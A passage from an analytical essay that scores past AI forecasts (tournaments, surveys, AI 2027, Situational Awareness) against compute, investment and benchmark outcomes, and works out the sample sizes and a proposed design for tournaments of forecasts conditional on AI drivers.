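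Some of the 49-point difference comes from definitions. The institute defined transformative AI as AI that makes world GDP in some year at least 15 percent higher than in any earlier year, whereas the model only requires that the compute be affordable. Superforecasters gave 13 percent and experts 25 percent on a less demanding question, about AI cheap enough to replace human labor entirely. The answers were also unreliable. The median superforecaster gave a 3.75 percent chance of the 15 percent GDP increase by 2070 but 3 percent by 2100, although anything that happens by 2070 has also happened by 2100.

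### The tournament's benchmark forecasts

By 2025, outcomes were available for 38 of the tournament's 172 questions. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reports the probability each group gave to the AI results that occurred, including those on MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, and QuALITY, a test of understanding long passages.

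| Result | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

The superforecasters gave lower forecasts than the experts for both spending and benchmarks, and the teams that expected a data shortage to keep models small had an obvious reason to expect modest scores. The forecasters may therefore have underestimated AI capabilities because they underestimated compute, but this evidence does not establish that.

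General caution about technology is a poor alternative explanation, because superforecasters and experts were both too optimistic about climate technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the median superforecaster had expected $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tons that year, while the forecasts were 0.32 million and 0.60 million, respectively.

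Still, the data cannot prove that low spending forecasts caused the low benchmark forecasts. As with Ada and Ben, identical forecasts can come from different response models. Suppose two forecasters each give high training spending a 5 percent chance and a benchmark result a 9 percent chance. If spending were high, the first would raise the chance of the result to 80 percent, and the second would leave it at 9. If spending turns out high and the result occurs, the first forecaster's error came mostly from the spending forecast, and the second's came from a response model in which spending makes no difference.

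The causation could also run the other way. Someone who thinks AI will disappoint its buyers will expect companies to spend less on it. One team suggested that recent spending might have been researchers showing off, and that companies would soon spend more sensibly. In that case, a low opinion of AI produced both the spending forecast and the benchmark forecast.

The institute could check whether the individuals who expected more spending also expected higher scores. A strong correlation would support the compute explanation, but general enthusiasm about AI would also produce one. Comparing groups gives even weaker evidence, because the spending and benchmark forecasts come from different sets of experts. Only five to seven AI specialists answered the questions on spending and efficiency, so Hadshar used the answers of all 14 to 19 experts who responded, about a third of whom worked in other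 fields. The benchmark figures come from domain experts alone.

The Olympiad result also depended on the compute used while answering, which the questions on training spending and efficiency did not cover. The AI systems that reached gold-medal level used a great deal of it because they produced long chains of reasoning.

Across all 38 questions, superforecasters and domain experts were almost equally accurate. The most and least accurate groups in the tournament differed by only 0.18 standard deviations, which was not statistically significant. Individual forecasters did no better than two simple formulas, one assuming no change and the other extending the current trend. The median of all forecasts was about one standard deviation more accurate, but still did not beat trend extrapolation. This reflects badly on the AI forecasts, because the teams had discussed the spending trend and decided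 that it could not last.

### Investment and coding in LEAP

The institute's LEAP panel has since made the same kind of error about investment. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that in the panel's first surveys, in 2025, the median expert expected global private AI investment to rise from $130 billion in 2024 to $260 billion by 2030. According to the Stanford AI Index, private investment grew 127.5 percent in 2025 alone, to about $345 billion. The panel's question used a series with a lower 2024 figure, but the same growth would take that series to about $296 billion. Investment therefore passed the 2030 forecast about five years early. The forecast missed this early growth, but a slump could still bring the 2030 figure back to $260 billion, so its final grade is open.

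LEAP's coding forecast failed even faster. In a survey that closed on December 20, 2025, the median expert expected the best score on the hard problems in LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark, to be 14 percent in 2026 and 33 percent by the end of 2030. By the time the Forecasting Research Institute published the results, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 had scored 33 percent.

A reader of the institute's post pointed out that this number was based on only 15 problems. Each of the four best models at the time of the survey had solved one, and together they had solved three different problems. GPT-5.2 solved five. With so few problems, a typical chance error is about 12 percentage points, and the forecast of 14 percent amounted to two problems. The benchmark regularly adds new problems, so later scores may be lower, but the institute will resolve the 2026 question at 33 percent or more.

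Both LEAP forecasts were too low, as in the tournament, but here the investment forecast can't explain the error in the benchmark forecast. The money that produced GPT-5.2 had been spent before the survey closed, so knowing exactly how much companies would invest through 2030 would not have helped an expert predict the performance of a model that was only weeks from being tested. The panel misjudged either the models that already existed or the difficulty of the problems.

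In the same survey, the median expert expected very large data centers to total 92 gigawatts in 2030, 2.6 times the 2024 level. This is a forecast of a driver, but it counts electricity for all kinds of computing. Converting it to AI compute would require assumptions about how much of the power goes to AI and how efficient the chips will be. The panelists did not supply these.

### The AI 2025 survey

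Around the start of 2025, the group AI Digest asked 421 people to forecast AI progress over the coming year. Most of them were early in their careers, and half expected machines that outperform people at every task by 2030. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* reports the median forecasts and the results.

| Question | At the start | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
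| RE-Bench, research engineering (human expert = 1) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified, software fixes | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench, cybersecurity competitions | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld, computer use | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath, advanced mathematics | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |

The survey did not ask about compute or capital spending. Of the quantities it did ask about, revenue is the closest to a driver because it helps pay for the next round of chips, though it is also an effect of what AI can already do. Actual revenue was almost twice what the forecasters predicted.

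About half of that miss came from a stale starting point. The $4.7 billion in the questionnaire included OpenAI's revenue for August 2024, and by December the companies were earning about $6.4 billion a year, 1.36 times as much. The rest came from underestimating growth. The forecasters expected revenue to multiply by 16 / 4.7 = 3.4, but it multiplied by 30.4 / 6.4 = 4.75, which is 1.4 times as much. Together, the two errors made the forecast too low by a factor of 1.9. Epoch AI notes that even with a better starting figure, the two- to threefold growth many respondents assumed would still have fallen well short.

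The forecasters underestimated revenue but overestimated SWE-bench Verified scores. If more revenue buys compute and compute raises scores, their low revenue forecast should have made their benchmark forecast too low. The opposite result is only weak evidence that they overestimated how much compute raises scores, because money earned during 2025 mostly pays for chips that run later and could not have done much for that year's scores. The benchmark was also near its ceiling, since all the models Epoch AI had tested on it could together solve only 87 percent of the problems.

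Optimism about AI's long-run prospects did not predict accuracy either. People who expected human-level machines before 2030 gave higher benchmark forecasts than those who expected them later, but the two groups were about equally accurate.

### Grading AI 2027

The AI Futures Project's *AI 2027*, published in April 2025, describes month by month how AI might automate AI research and surpass humans during 2027. Because it gives paths for both compute and capabilities, it comes closer to a conditional forecast than any of the surveys. The project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) gives each number in the scenario a pace, which is 1 if events were on schedule and 0.5 if they moved half as fast.

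Compute growth was mostly on pace with the scenario, except perhaps for the largest training run, which the project was very uncertain about. OpenAI's annualized revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly ahead of the predicted $18 billion. Its valuation reached $500 billion in October 2025, four months later than in the scenario. The coding forecast did worse. The scenario predicted that the best score on SWE-bench Verified would rise from 72 to 85 percent by the middle of 2025, but it rose only to 74.5 percent, a gain of 2.5 points instead of 13.

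The project first averaged the predictions within each category, such as compute or revenue, and then combined the categories. This gave an overall pace of 58 to 66 percent, depending on the method. Averaging the 15 individual predictions instead gave a mean of 75 percent and a median of 84, because seven of the 15 were about compute. If those seven had been exactly on pace, the other eight must have averaged

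(15 × 0.75 − 7 × 1) / 8 = 0.53.

An overall average between 58 and 84 percent therefore combines drivers that were roughly on schedule with outcomes that were progressing at perhaps half the forecast pace. The project preferred the category average because most of its uncertainty about AI timelines is about how much capability a given amount of compute will produce.

Neither capability measure shows that compute produced less capability than the scenario assumed, although the slower capability progress looks like response error because compute was close to the scenario's path. METR's time horizon at 80 percent reliability moved at 0.66 times the pace of the curve the project originally published, but that curve contained an error. Against a central path from the project's own model, time horizon moved at 1.04 times the predicted pace, which is on schedule. AI's contribution to the speed of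 software research was behind schedule mainly because the project had lowered its estimate of that contribution at the start of 2025.

The project also used the grades to revise its forecast. If progress continued at 65 percent of the scenario's pace, the period from full automation of coding to superintelligence would run from late 2027 to mid-2029. Allowing for slower growth in training compute and in the number of researchers moved this period to between mid-2028 and mid-2030. The project could make this adjustment only because it had a model in which it could change the path of the drivers.

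Within months, the AI Futures Project shortened its timelines again. Its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Daniel Kokotajlo's median date for an AI that a company would choose to keep over its programmers from late 2029 to the middle of 2028, and Eli Lifland's from early 2032 to the middle of 2030. Kokotajlo had cut his estimate of the doubling time for METR's time horizon from 5.5 months to 4, and Lifland had cut his to 4.5. They also cited the fast growth of coding agents' revenue. None of their main reasons was a change in the compute they expected, so the surprise was in how capabilities responded to compute.

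Later in 2026 the project put the overall pace at 70 to 90 percent. This isn't directly comparable with the earlier figure, because the project had dropped the mid-2025 benchmark predictions and the late-2025 compute predictions, and had split its estimate of AI's contribution to research into public and internal versions. Removing the lagging benchmark would by itself raise the average, while removing compute predictions that were on pace would lower it. The project also decided that its forecasts would from then on assume that AI develops as fast as technically feasible, so a government slowdown would void them.

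### Situational Awareness

In June 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in his essay *Situational Awareness* that AI could plausibly do the work of an AI researcher by 2027. His argument rests on three drivers, each adding about half an order of magnitude of effective compute a year: training compute, algorithmic efficiency and "unhobbling", his term for techniques such as tool use that let a model apply abilities it already has. He also predicted investment, chip production, electricity use and revenue.

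An audit a year later found most of the drivers near Aschenbrenner's trend lines. His figures implied about $300 billion of AI capital spending in 2025, and four large companies together planned to spend about $320 billion, though not all of it on AI. Chip production and electricity contracts were also on track. The largest training cluster was behind, with 100,000 to 150,000 advanced chips instead of the 300,000 his trend required.

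Whether training compute matched the forecast depended on the company. Growth of half an order of magnitude (OOM) a year from GPT-4's roughly 2 × 10²⁵ operations in March 2023 gives about 3 × 10²⁶ by July 2025. According to the audit, recent OpenAI and Anthropic models were a third to half an OOM below that line, and xAI's Grok 3 was above it. Epoch AI estimates that Grok 4, released a month after the audit, used about 5 × 10²⁶ operations, which is also above the line.

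The audit's support for the other two drivers is much weaker. It estimated algorithmic progress by multiplying published savings from individual techniques, and got 0.2 to 0.8 OOMs a year. For unhobbling, it converted benchmark gains into effective compute and got 0.2 to 0.9. With ranges that wide, Aschenbrenner's half an OOM would have passed almost any test. Converting benchmark gains into a driver is also circular, as is inferring algorithmic efficiency from the outcome.

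Revenue was the weakest indicator for Aschenbrenner's forecasts in 2025. OpenAI's $20 billion at the end of that year just reached the bottom of his range of $20 billion to $40 billion. An evaluation in March 2026, mostly written by Anthropic's Claude, still called revenue the clearest miss. Aschenbrenner had expected a leading company to earn at a rate of $100 billion a year by the middle of 2026, and the evaluation put the highest rate at $60 billion. Readers replied that missing by less than a factor of two, with months left, was not bad for a two-year-old forecast.

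Another reader's scorecard from 2026 listed the growth of capabilities, the pace of scaling and capital spending as on track. The one forecast it counted as wrong was that openly available models would fall far behind, since the best Chinese ones were only three to six months behind the frontier. It left undecided the forecasts of AGI by 2027 and of a government takeover of the leading AI projects.

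So far the grades mostly cover the inputs. Aschenbrenner's response model, which predicts that growth in effective compute will produce an AI that can do a researcher's job, can be tested in 2027. If the drivers follow his trend lines until then and AI still cannot do the job, a shortfall in compute will not explain the miss.

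## The difficulty of collecting enough conditional forecasts

*AI 2027* contains 15 numerical predictions that could be graded against events in 2025. It takes hundreds of scored forecasts to tell whether one group of forecasters understands the effect of compute better than another, and conditional questions produce scores slowly because most of their conditions are never met.

### Counting the branches

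Suppose a tournament organizer wants forecasts conditional on training compute, investment and regulation, with a low, a middle and a high level for each. There are 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 scenarios, and only one of them will occur. A forecaster who answers ten questions under every scenario enters 270 probabilities, only ten of which can be scored. Adding a fourth driver with three levels, such as research effort, would raise the total to 810, and still only ten could be scored.

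If the 27 scenarios were equally likely, each would have a 3.7 percent chance, so the scoring would give forecasters little reason to think hard about any of them. In practice a few scenarios account for most of the probability, because investment pays for compute, so the two rise together. The organizer can drop the unlikely combinations, though those combinations may be the ones that interest governments most.

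### How many questions a comparison takes

Suppose the organizer wants to detect a 0.02 difference between two groups' average Brier scores. *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation* (Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues, 2026) found a gap of about that size between two AI forecasters, Google's Gemini 3 Pro (0.134) and OpenAI's smaller GPT-5 Mini (0.155).

For each question, the organizer subtracts one group's penalty from the other's. If those differences have a standard deviation of 0.15, the number of questions needed is

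*n* = ((1.96 + 0.84) × 0.15 / 0.02)² = 441.

The 1.96 limits false alarms to 5 percent in a two-sided test, and the 0.84 gives an 80 percent chance of detecting a real difference. The assumed standard deviation of 0.15 is realistic. In another experiment, Bosse and colleagues compared two methods on 500 questions. The better one led by 0.009 and came out ahead in 94.4 percent of random resamples of the questions, which implies a standard deviation of about 0.13. An 80 percent chance of detecting such a small lead would take about 1,550 questions.

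The calculation assumes that both groups answer the same questions, as the AI models in *Can LLMs Predict the Future?* (2026) did with 3,000 questions from the prediction market Polymarket. A hard question raises both groups' penalties, so subtracting one group's penalty from the other's removes most of the variation caused by difficulty. Without that subtraction, a single forecaster's scores in Bosse and colleagues' test vary by about 0.23 from question to question, so two groups that answered different questions would need about 2,000 questions each.

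Making forecasts conditional increases the number of questions needed. If each condition has a 30 percent chance of occurring, the organizer must ask 441 / 0.3 = 1,470 questions to get 441 scores on average. If each question instead asks for one forecast in case the condition occurs and another in case it doesn't, 441 questions are enough, because one of the two forecasts can always be scored. Each forecaster then enters 882 probabilities instead of 1,470, and the organizer writes and resolves less than a third as many questions.

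The saving in questions applies only to comparing the groups' overall accuracy. About 132 of the 441 scores would fall on the 30 percent branch. Comparing the groups on that branch still requires 1,470 questions, or 2,940 probabilities from each forecaster who answers both sides. With all 27 scenarios, 441 questions would require 11,907 probabilities from each forecaster, or about 200 hours of work at one a minute.

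### One path of compute

These numbers also assume that the questions are independent. If all 1,470 questions share the condition "training compute grows at least fourfold a year", and that condition has a 30 percent chance of being met, the organizer has a 30 percent chance of getting 1,470 scores and a 70 percent chance of getting none, rather than 441 scores.

Asking both branches guarantees scores, but one path of compute still produces all of them. Suppose a new training method raises every benchmark score in 2028. Forecasters who expected a lot from compute would do well on every question, although their response model had nothing to do with it. If the differences between the groups' penalties have an average correlation of *ρ* from question to question, *n* questions are worth only

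*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*)

independent ones. With a correlation of 0.05, 441 questions are worth 19, and no number of further questions would bring the total above 20.

Bosse and colleagues chose questions on subjects as different as hurricanes, court cases and bond yields partly to avoid this problem. A test of beliefs about compute can't cover such varied subjects. Recruiting more forecasters doesn't help, because this adds no outcomes. The organizer needs conditions and outcomes that differ by year, company or country, so that some of them can turn out differently than expected, independently of the others.

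### Answers that contradict each other

Forecasters who answer under several scenarios often contradict themselves. In their study of AI's economic effects, Karger and colleagues flagged any unconditional forecast that fell outside the range of the same person's conditional ones. They also flagged unlikely or impossible answers, such as forecasts that moved in an unusual direction between the slow-progress and rapid-progress scenarios, growth below −2 or above 30 percent, and job shares that added up to more than 100 percent. They then emailed the experts and superforecasters, who could revise or keep their answers, and paid $50 to those who spent substantial time on the review.

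Only the first kind of flag led to exclusion, because an average can't lie outside the range of the numbers it averages. The rule removed the 2030 growth forecasts of 106 of the 401 members of the public but only three of the 69 economists. The review and exclusions changed the results little, lowering the economists' median growth forecast under rapid progress from 3.5 to 3.3 percent.

This rule is too lenient for scoring. Suppose an economist forecasts growth of 2.0, 2.6 and 3.3 percent under the three scenarios and assigns those scenarios the economists' average probabilities. Her answers imply an unconditional forecast of 2.5 percent, but she would pass with any from 2.0 to 3.3 percent. Another check compared the implied and stated forecasts, but it flagged a response only if they differed by more than five times the stated forecast.

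Splitting the variance of the forecasts required a stricter test, which also used each person's range of uncertainty. Suppose a forecaster gives rapid progress a 20 percent chance and expects growth of 4.5 percent if it happens and 2.5 percent overall. She must then expect 2.0 percent if it doesn't happen. The gap between the scenarios alone creates a variance of 0.2 × 0.8 × 2.5² = 1.0, so her total variance must be at least that large. If she reports an overall standard deviation of 0.8 points, her total variance is only 0.64, and her answers are inconsistent. Karger and colleagues dropped such forecasts from the analysis. The table gives the share they dropped, across five outcomes and two dates.

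| Group | Lowest share dropped | Highest share dropped |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 0% | 17% |
| Economists | 6% | 16% |
| AI experts | 10% | 30% |
| General public | 22% | 42% |

Some of these failures may come from the method, because Karger and colleagues fitted standard curves to three percentiles, and a poor fit can look like a contradiction. But the superforecasters, who have the most practice with probabilities, failed less often than the public on every outcome.

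People combine probabilities badly. In the conjunction fallacy, they judge two events together to be more likely than one of them alone. *Latent Coherence* (Potash, 2026) cites research that attributes such errors to people's reliance on the few cases that come to mind. Conditional questions make the mistake easy to miss, because forecasters never state the probability that the condition and the outcome will both occur. Tetlock's political experts made a related error by changing their minds less than their own conditional answers required.

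### Compute that nobody discloses

Even a coherent forecast conditional on compute may never be scored, because AI companies rarely publish how much compute they used. In early 2026 the AI Futures Project tried to determine whether any leading company had done a substantially larger training run than the one behind GPT-4.5, which OpenAI released in February 2025. Its best guess was that none had, but it could not rule one out. If "a larger run than GPT-4.5 by the end of 2025" had been a condition, nobody outside the companies could have said with confidence whether it had been met.

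Companies have also made it harder to say what counts as one training run. Outsiders generally guess that OpenAI made GPT-4o, GPT-5 and GPT-5.1 by continuing to train the same base model in different ways, though OpenAI has not confirmed this. A condition about the compute used in the largest training run would need a rule for whether to count the base model's compute once, again for each model trained from it, or not at all.

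Suppose a forecast is conditional on training compute growing at least fourfold in a year, and the best estimate is that it grew fivefold. If that estimate has a standard error of 0.2 orders of magnitude (a factor of about 1.6), there is a 31 percent chance that compute grew less than fourfold and the organizer would score the wrong branch.

One solution is to condition on a published estimate, such as Epoch AI's figure on a fixed date. The condition then always resolves, but forecasters must predict the estimate rather than the true value, and errors in the estimate become part of their response error. Capital spending is a safer condition because listed companies must report it, although it is further from capabilities in the causal chain.

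### Asking for a response curve

An organizer can avoid discarding forecasts whose conditions never occur by asking for the outcome at three or four values of a driver and interpolating between the answers. Suppose a forecaster gives a milestone a 30 percent chance if sales of AI computing power grow 1.5-fold, 50 percent if they grow 2.5-fold, and 70 percent if they grow fourfold. If sales then grow threefold, which is 39 percent of the way from 2.5-fold to fourfold on a logarithmic scale, the organizer scores her on a forecast of 50 + 0.39 × 20 = 58 percent.

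Curves also reduce the number of scenarios. If the drivers' effects add up, a forecaster can cover three drivers with three values each by giving one central forecast and the change from it for each driver's other two values, which takes seven answers instead of 27. But the effects may not add up. For example, extra investment does little for a company if export controls prevent it from buying chips.

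The other main assumption is that the outcome changes smoothly between the points. A forecaster who expects a sudden jump at threefold growth can't express it in three answers, and she may get a better expected score by misreporting them so that the line passes closer to her real belief. More points reduce this problem but take more of her time. The curve is also unreliable for values beyond its ends.

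The closest examples of forecast curves conditional on AI drivers are written models, such as Whitfill and colleagues' model of time horizon under a compute slowdown. No published survey appears to have collected such curves from many forecasters and scored them.

### Shorter questions

Questions that resolve within months would produce more scores. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022), in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, propose groups of early indicators, each strongly correlated with the long-run outcome but only weakly with the others. They expect tournaments on these indicators to benefit more from forecasters who keep updating over short periods than from people with a long view.

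This remedy assumes that a driver can change the outcome noticeably in the time allowed, which is doubtful for compute. Training compute that grows fivefold a year grows about 1.5-fold in a quarter, and at 2.5-fold a year it grows about 1.26-fold. By then, the faster path is ahead by 19 percent, or 0.075 orders of magnitude. If every order of magnitude adds 10 points to a benchmark score, the two branches differ by less than one point, which random variation in the test would easily hide. Chips bought in one quarter may also train models released a year later.

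Short-horizon questions about regulation have a different problem. Bosse and colleagues found that when a large institution had announced a plan, it almost never carried the plan out within three months. Conditions about new AI rules would therefore nearly always fail, which would void every forecast on the "yes" branch. This has already happened to short-horizon conditional pairs about AI, including those on Metaculus about compute restrictions.

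### Scoring forecasters against each other

Reciprocal scoring can score a conditional forecast even if its condition never occurs, because it compares forecasters with one another instead of with events. In the version that Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock describe, an organizer randomly assigns highly accurate forecasters to two separate teams, and each team predicts the other's median forecast. For example, a team could learn within days how well it predicted the other team's forecast for AI after a worldwide pause in training.

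Reciprocal scoring works only if forecasters do best by thinking about the question and reporting an honest answer. If the teams can communicate, they can agree on a number. If each team expects the other to answer 50 percent without thinking, 50 percent is also a good answer for a lazy forecaster. The rules therefore have to make collusion and low-effort guessing impractical. Karger and colleagues call the results a "silver-standard" measure and would trust them only where they reduce noise or bias or help to predict objective outcomes. One test is to score each long-run question reciprocally now and objectively later. They report that reciprocal and objective scores are highly correlated in the short run.

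When good forecasters share a wrong response model, reciprocal scoring rewards them for sharing it, and good rules can't fix this. The superforecasters in the 2022 tournament gave AI a 2.3 percent chance of the gold-medal performance it later achieved at the Mathematical Olympiad. A second team that predicted a median of 3 percent for them would have had a nearly perfect reciprocal score, even though the superforecasters' forecast had a Brier penalty of 0.95 on the actual outcome. No published study appears to have used reciprocal scoring on branches about compute or AI investment.

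### Questions written by language models

FutureSearch has automated much of the work of writing and resolving questions. Bosse and colleagues began with 2,500 news articles and company revenue forecasts, which AI agents with web access turned into 14,073 draft questions with precise resolution rules. Other agents rejected questions that were trivial, ambiguous or hard to resolve, and removing duplicates left 1,499 questions about events from mid-October to the end of December 2025.

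Three copies of an agent based on Gemini 3 Pro looked up each answer in January 2026, and one based on Claude Opus 4.5 stepped in when they disagreed. An expert then checked 100 of the questions by hand. Three should have been annulled and the system had answered four wrongly, so Bosse and colleagues estimate that about 96 percent of the questions are sound and that the system resolves about 95 percent correctly. They estimate that about 8 percent of Metaculus questions are annulled. The expert's checks took an average of 13 minutes per question, so a person would need about 320 hours to resolve the 1,470 questions in the sample-size example.

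The system would need changes to handle conditional questions, which Bosse and colleagues list as future work along with questions focused on AI development. An agent would have to resolve both the condition and the outcome, and if it got each right 95 percent of the time, about 10 percent of pairs would contain an error. The agents also rarely annulled questions. The Gemini agents alone would have annulled none of the 1,499, and even with the tiebreaker the system annulled only one of the three it should have. An agent that accepts whatever a search turns up would probably rule on whether the condition was met even when nobody outside the company knows the training compute. Automation makes questions easier to produce, but it doesn't supply missing facts or show what would have happened with a different amount of compute.

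### Answers from language models

Language models can also answer questions about many branches without fatigue. Potash put 1,590 questions to GPT-6.1 Sol for about $4, while Karger and colleagues paid their experts $100 an hour. This helps only if the models' conditional answers are good.

Potash tested whether seven models' direct answers matched their conditional answers. In one type of problem, the model read reports about a claim, along with each source's past record. It then gave the probability that the claim was true, the probability that a source was careful, and the probability of the claim if the source was careful and if it was not. The model received each question separately, so it could not adjust one answer to fit another.

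GPT-6.1 Sol's direct answers differed from the weighted average of its conditional answers by 1.5 percentage points on average, and Claude Opus 5.5's by 1.9. Claude Haiku 5.5, Gemini 3.8 Flash and DeepSeek V4-Pro were less consistent, and the inconsistency persisted when Potash reworded the questions. Longer reasoning did not help. Most models did well when the problem stated every probability and worse when it gave only descriptions such as "usually". Forecasts about AI drivers resemble the second kind of problem because nobody supplies the probabilities.

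When a model's direct answer was far from the one calculated from its conditional forecasts, the direct answer was on average 2 to 5 times as far from the truth as when the two nearly matched. An organizer could make this comparison for branches that never occur and discard the most inconsistent answers, but it can't show which of the two answers is wrong. Gemini's direct answers were usually less accurate than its calculated ones, while for Haiku and DeepSeek the calculated answers were less accurate. A model can also be consistent but inaccurate. GPT-6.1 Sol's errors were about four times as large as its inconsistencies.

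De Finetti's bets give another measure. Suppose a model gives the same answers as Ada, 70 percent for fast compute growth and a milestone probability of 60 percent if growth is fast and 20 percent if it is slow, but puts the milestone at 55 percent overall instead of 48. A bettor sells the model a ticket for 55 cents that pays a dollar if the milestone occurs. To cover that ticket, the bettor buys a milestone ticket for each branch, at 60 and 20 cents, with a refund if the branch doesn't occur, and pays 28 cents for a bet that returns 40 if growth is fast. After the refund and any return on that bet, the cover costs 48 cents in either branch, so the bettor gains 7 cents whatever happens.

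Andrews and Sarkar (2026), in *Dutch Books for Language Models*, calculated the largest guaranteed profit of this kind from models' forecasts about stock returns. The forecasts were substantially incoherent, and more so when the events had more logical connections. Irrelevant details in the question could increase the incoherence tenfold. A set of 27 linked scenarios has many such connections, so coherent forecasts for it would probably be hard to get.

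Both tests are recent, and neither concerns drivers of AI such as compute and investment. The nearest example is FutureSearch's pair of forecasts about a legislative pause on training, but one pair isn't enough to establish a model's accuracy. Past questions about compute are hard to use instead, because the training data of a model trained after the events may include the outcomes.

### A minimum design

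A workable tournament would combine response curves, drivers with published values and repeated rounds, and would leave out training compute until companies disclose it. The table shows one version.

| Element | Choice | Resolution source |
|---|---|---|
| First driver | Computing power of AI chips sold over four quarters, at 1.5, 2.5 and 4 times the previous four | Epoch AI's estimate on a fixed date |
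| Second driver | Combined capital spending of Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle over the same quarters, at 1, 1.4 and 2 times the previous four | The companies' quarterly reports |
| Regulation | All forecasts are void if the United States, China or the European Union caps training compute by law before the outcome date | Published laws |
| Capability outcomes | METR's time horizon at 50 and at 80 percent reliability, and the best scores on six new benchmarks | METR and the benchmarks' own results pages |
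| Economic outcomes | Annualized revenue of OpenAI and of Anthropic, US labor productivity growth, and the US unemployment rate | Company statements or Epoch AI, and the US Bureau of Labor Statistics |

Forecasters would answer in January and July of 2027 and 2028. Each round would condition on the drivers over the next 12 months and measure the outcomes 24 months after the forecast, so the first results would arrive in early 2029 and the last in mid-2030. The year between the driver period and the outcome gives new chips time to affect the outcome and prevents later capability gains from affecting the condition.

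For each of the 12 outcomes, the organizer would set a threshold that a pilot group thinks has about a 50% chance of being passed. Each forecaster would give the probability that the outcome passes the threshold at each driver's three values, plus one unconditional probability. That is 84 probabilities a round, compared with 324 for all 27 scenarios. Forecasters would also give a probability distribution for each driver, so that the organizer can calculate a driver score and check that the conditional probabilities, weighted by that distribution, average to within, say, 5 percentage points of the unconditional forecast.

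Each outcome should have two separate curves, one conditional on Epoch AI's chip estimates and one on capital spending. Each curve should average over everything it doesn't specify. If Epoch AI stopped publishing its estimates, the organizer could still score the capital spending curves. Benchmarks should have at least 100 problems and a best score below 50 percent at the start, because small tests give noisy scores and scores on old tests approach the maximum. METR's time horizon may need replacing because it is becoming harder to measure.

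The organizer could then compare each forecaster's curve with a flat line at her unconditional forecast. If the curves score better, the forecasters know something about how AI responds to the driver. Language models could serve as an inexpensive comparison group by answering the same questions.

Four rounds of 12 outcomes give 48 scores for each driver. With the standard deviation of 0.15 used earlier, that is enough to detect a Brier difference of about 0.06 if the outcomes are independent, and about 0.11 if their average correlation is 0.05. The design could detect large differences in how well groups understand compute, but not a difference of 0.02. Asking the same questions about the best Chinese models would add a partly separate path of compute, because export controls limit the chips that Chinese companies can buy. For this, the organizer would need a published estimate of how many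 chips those companies get.
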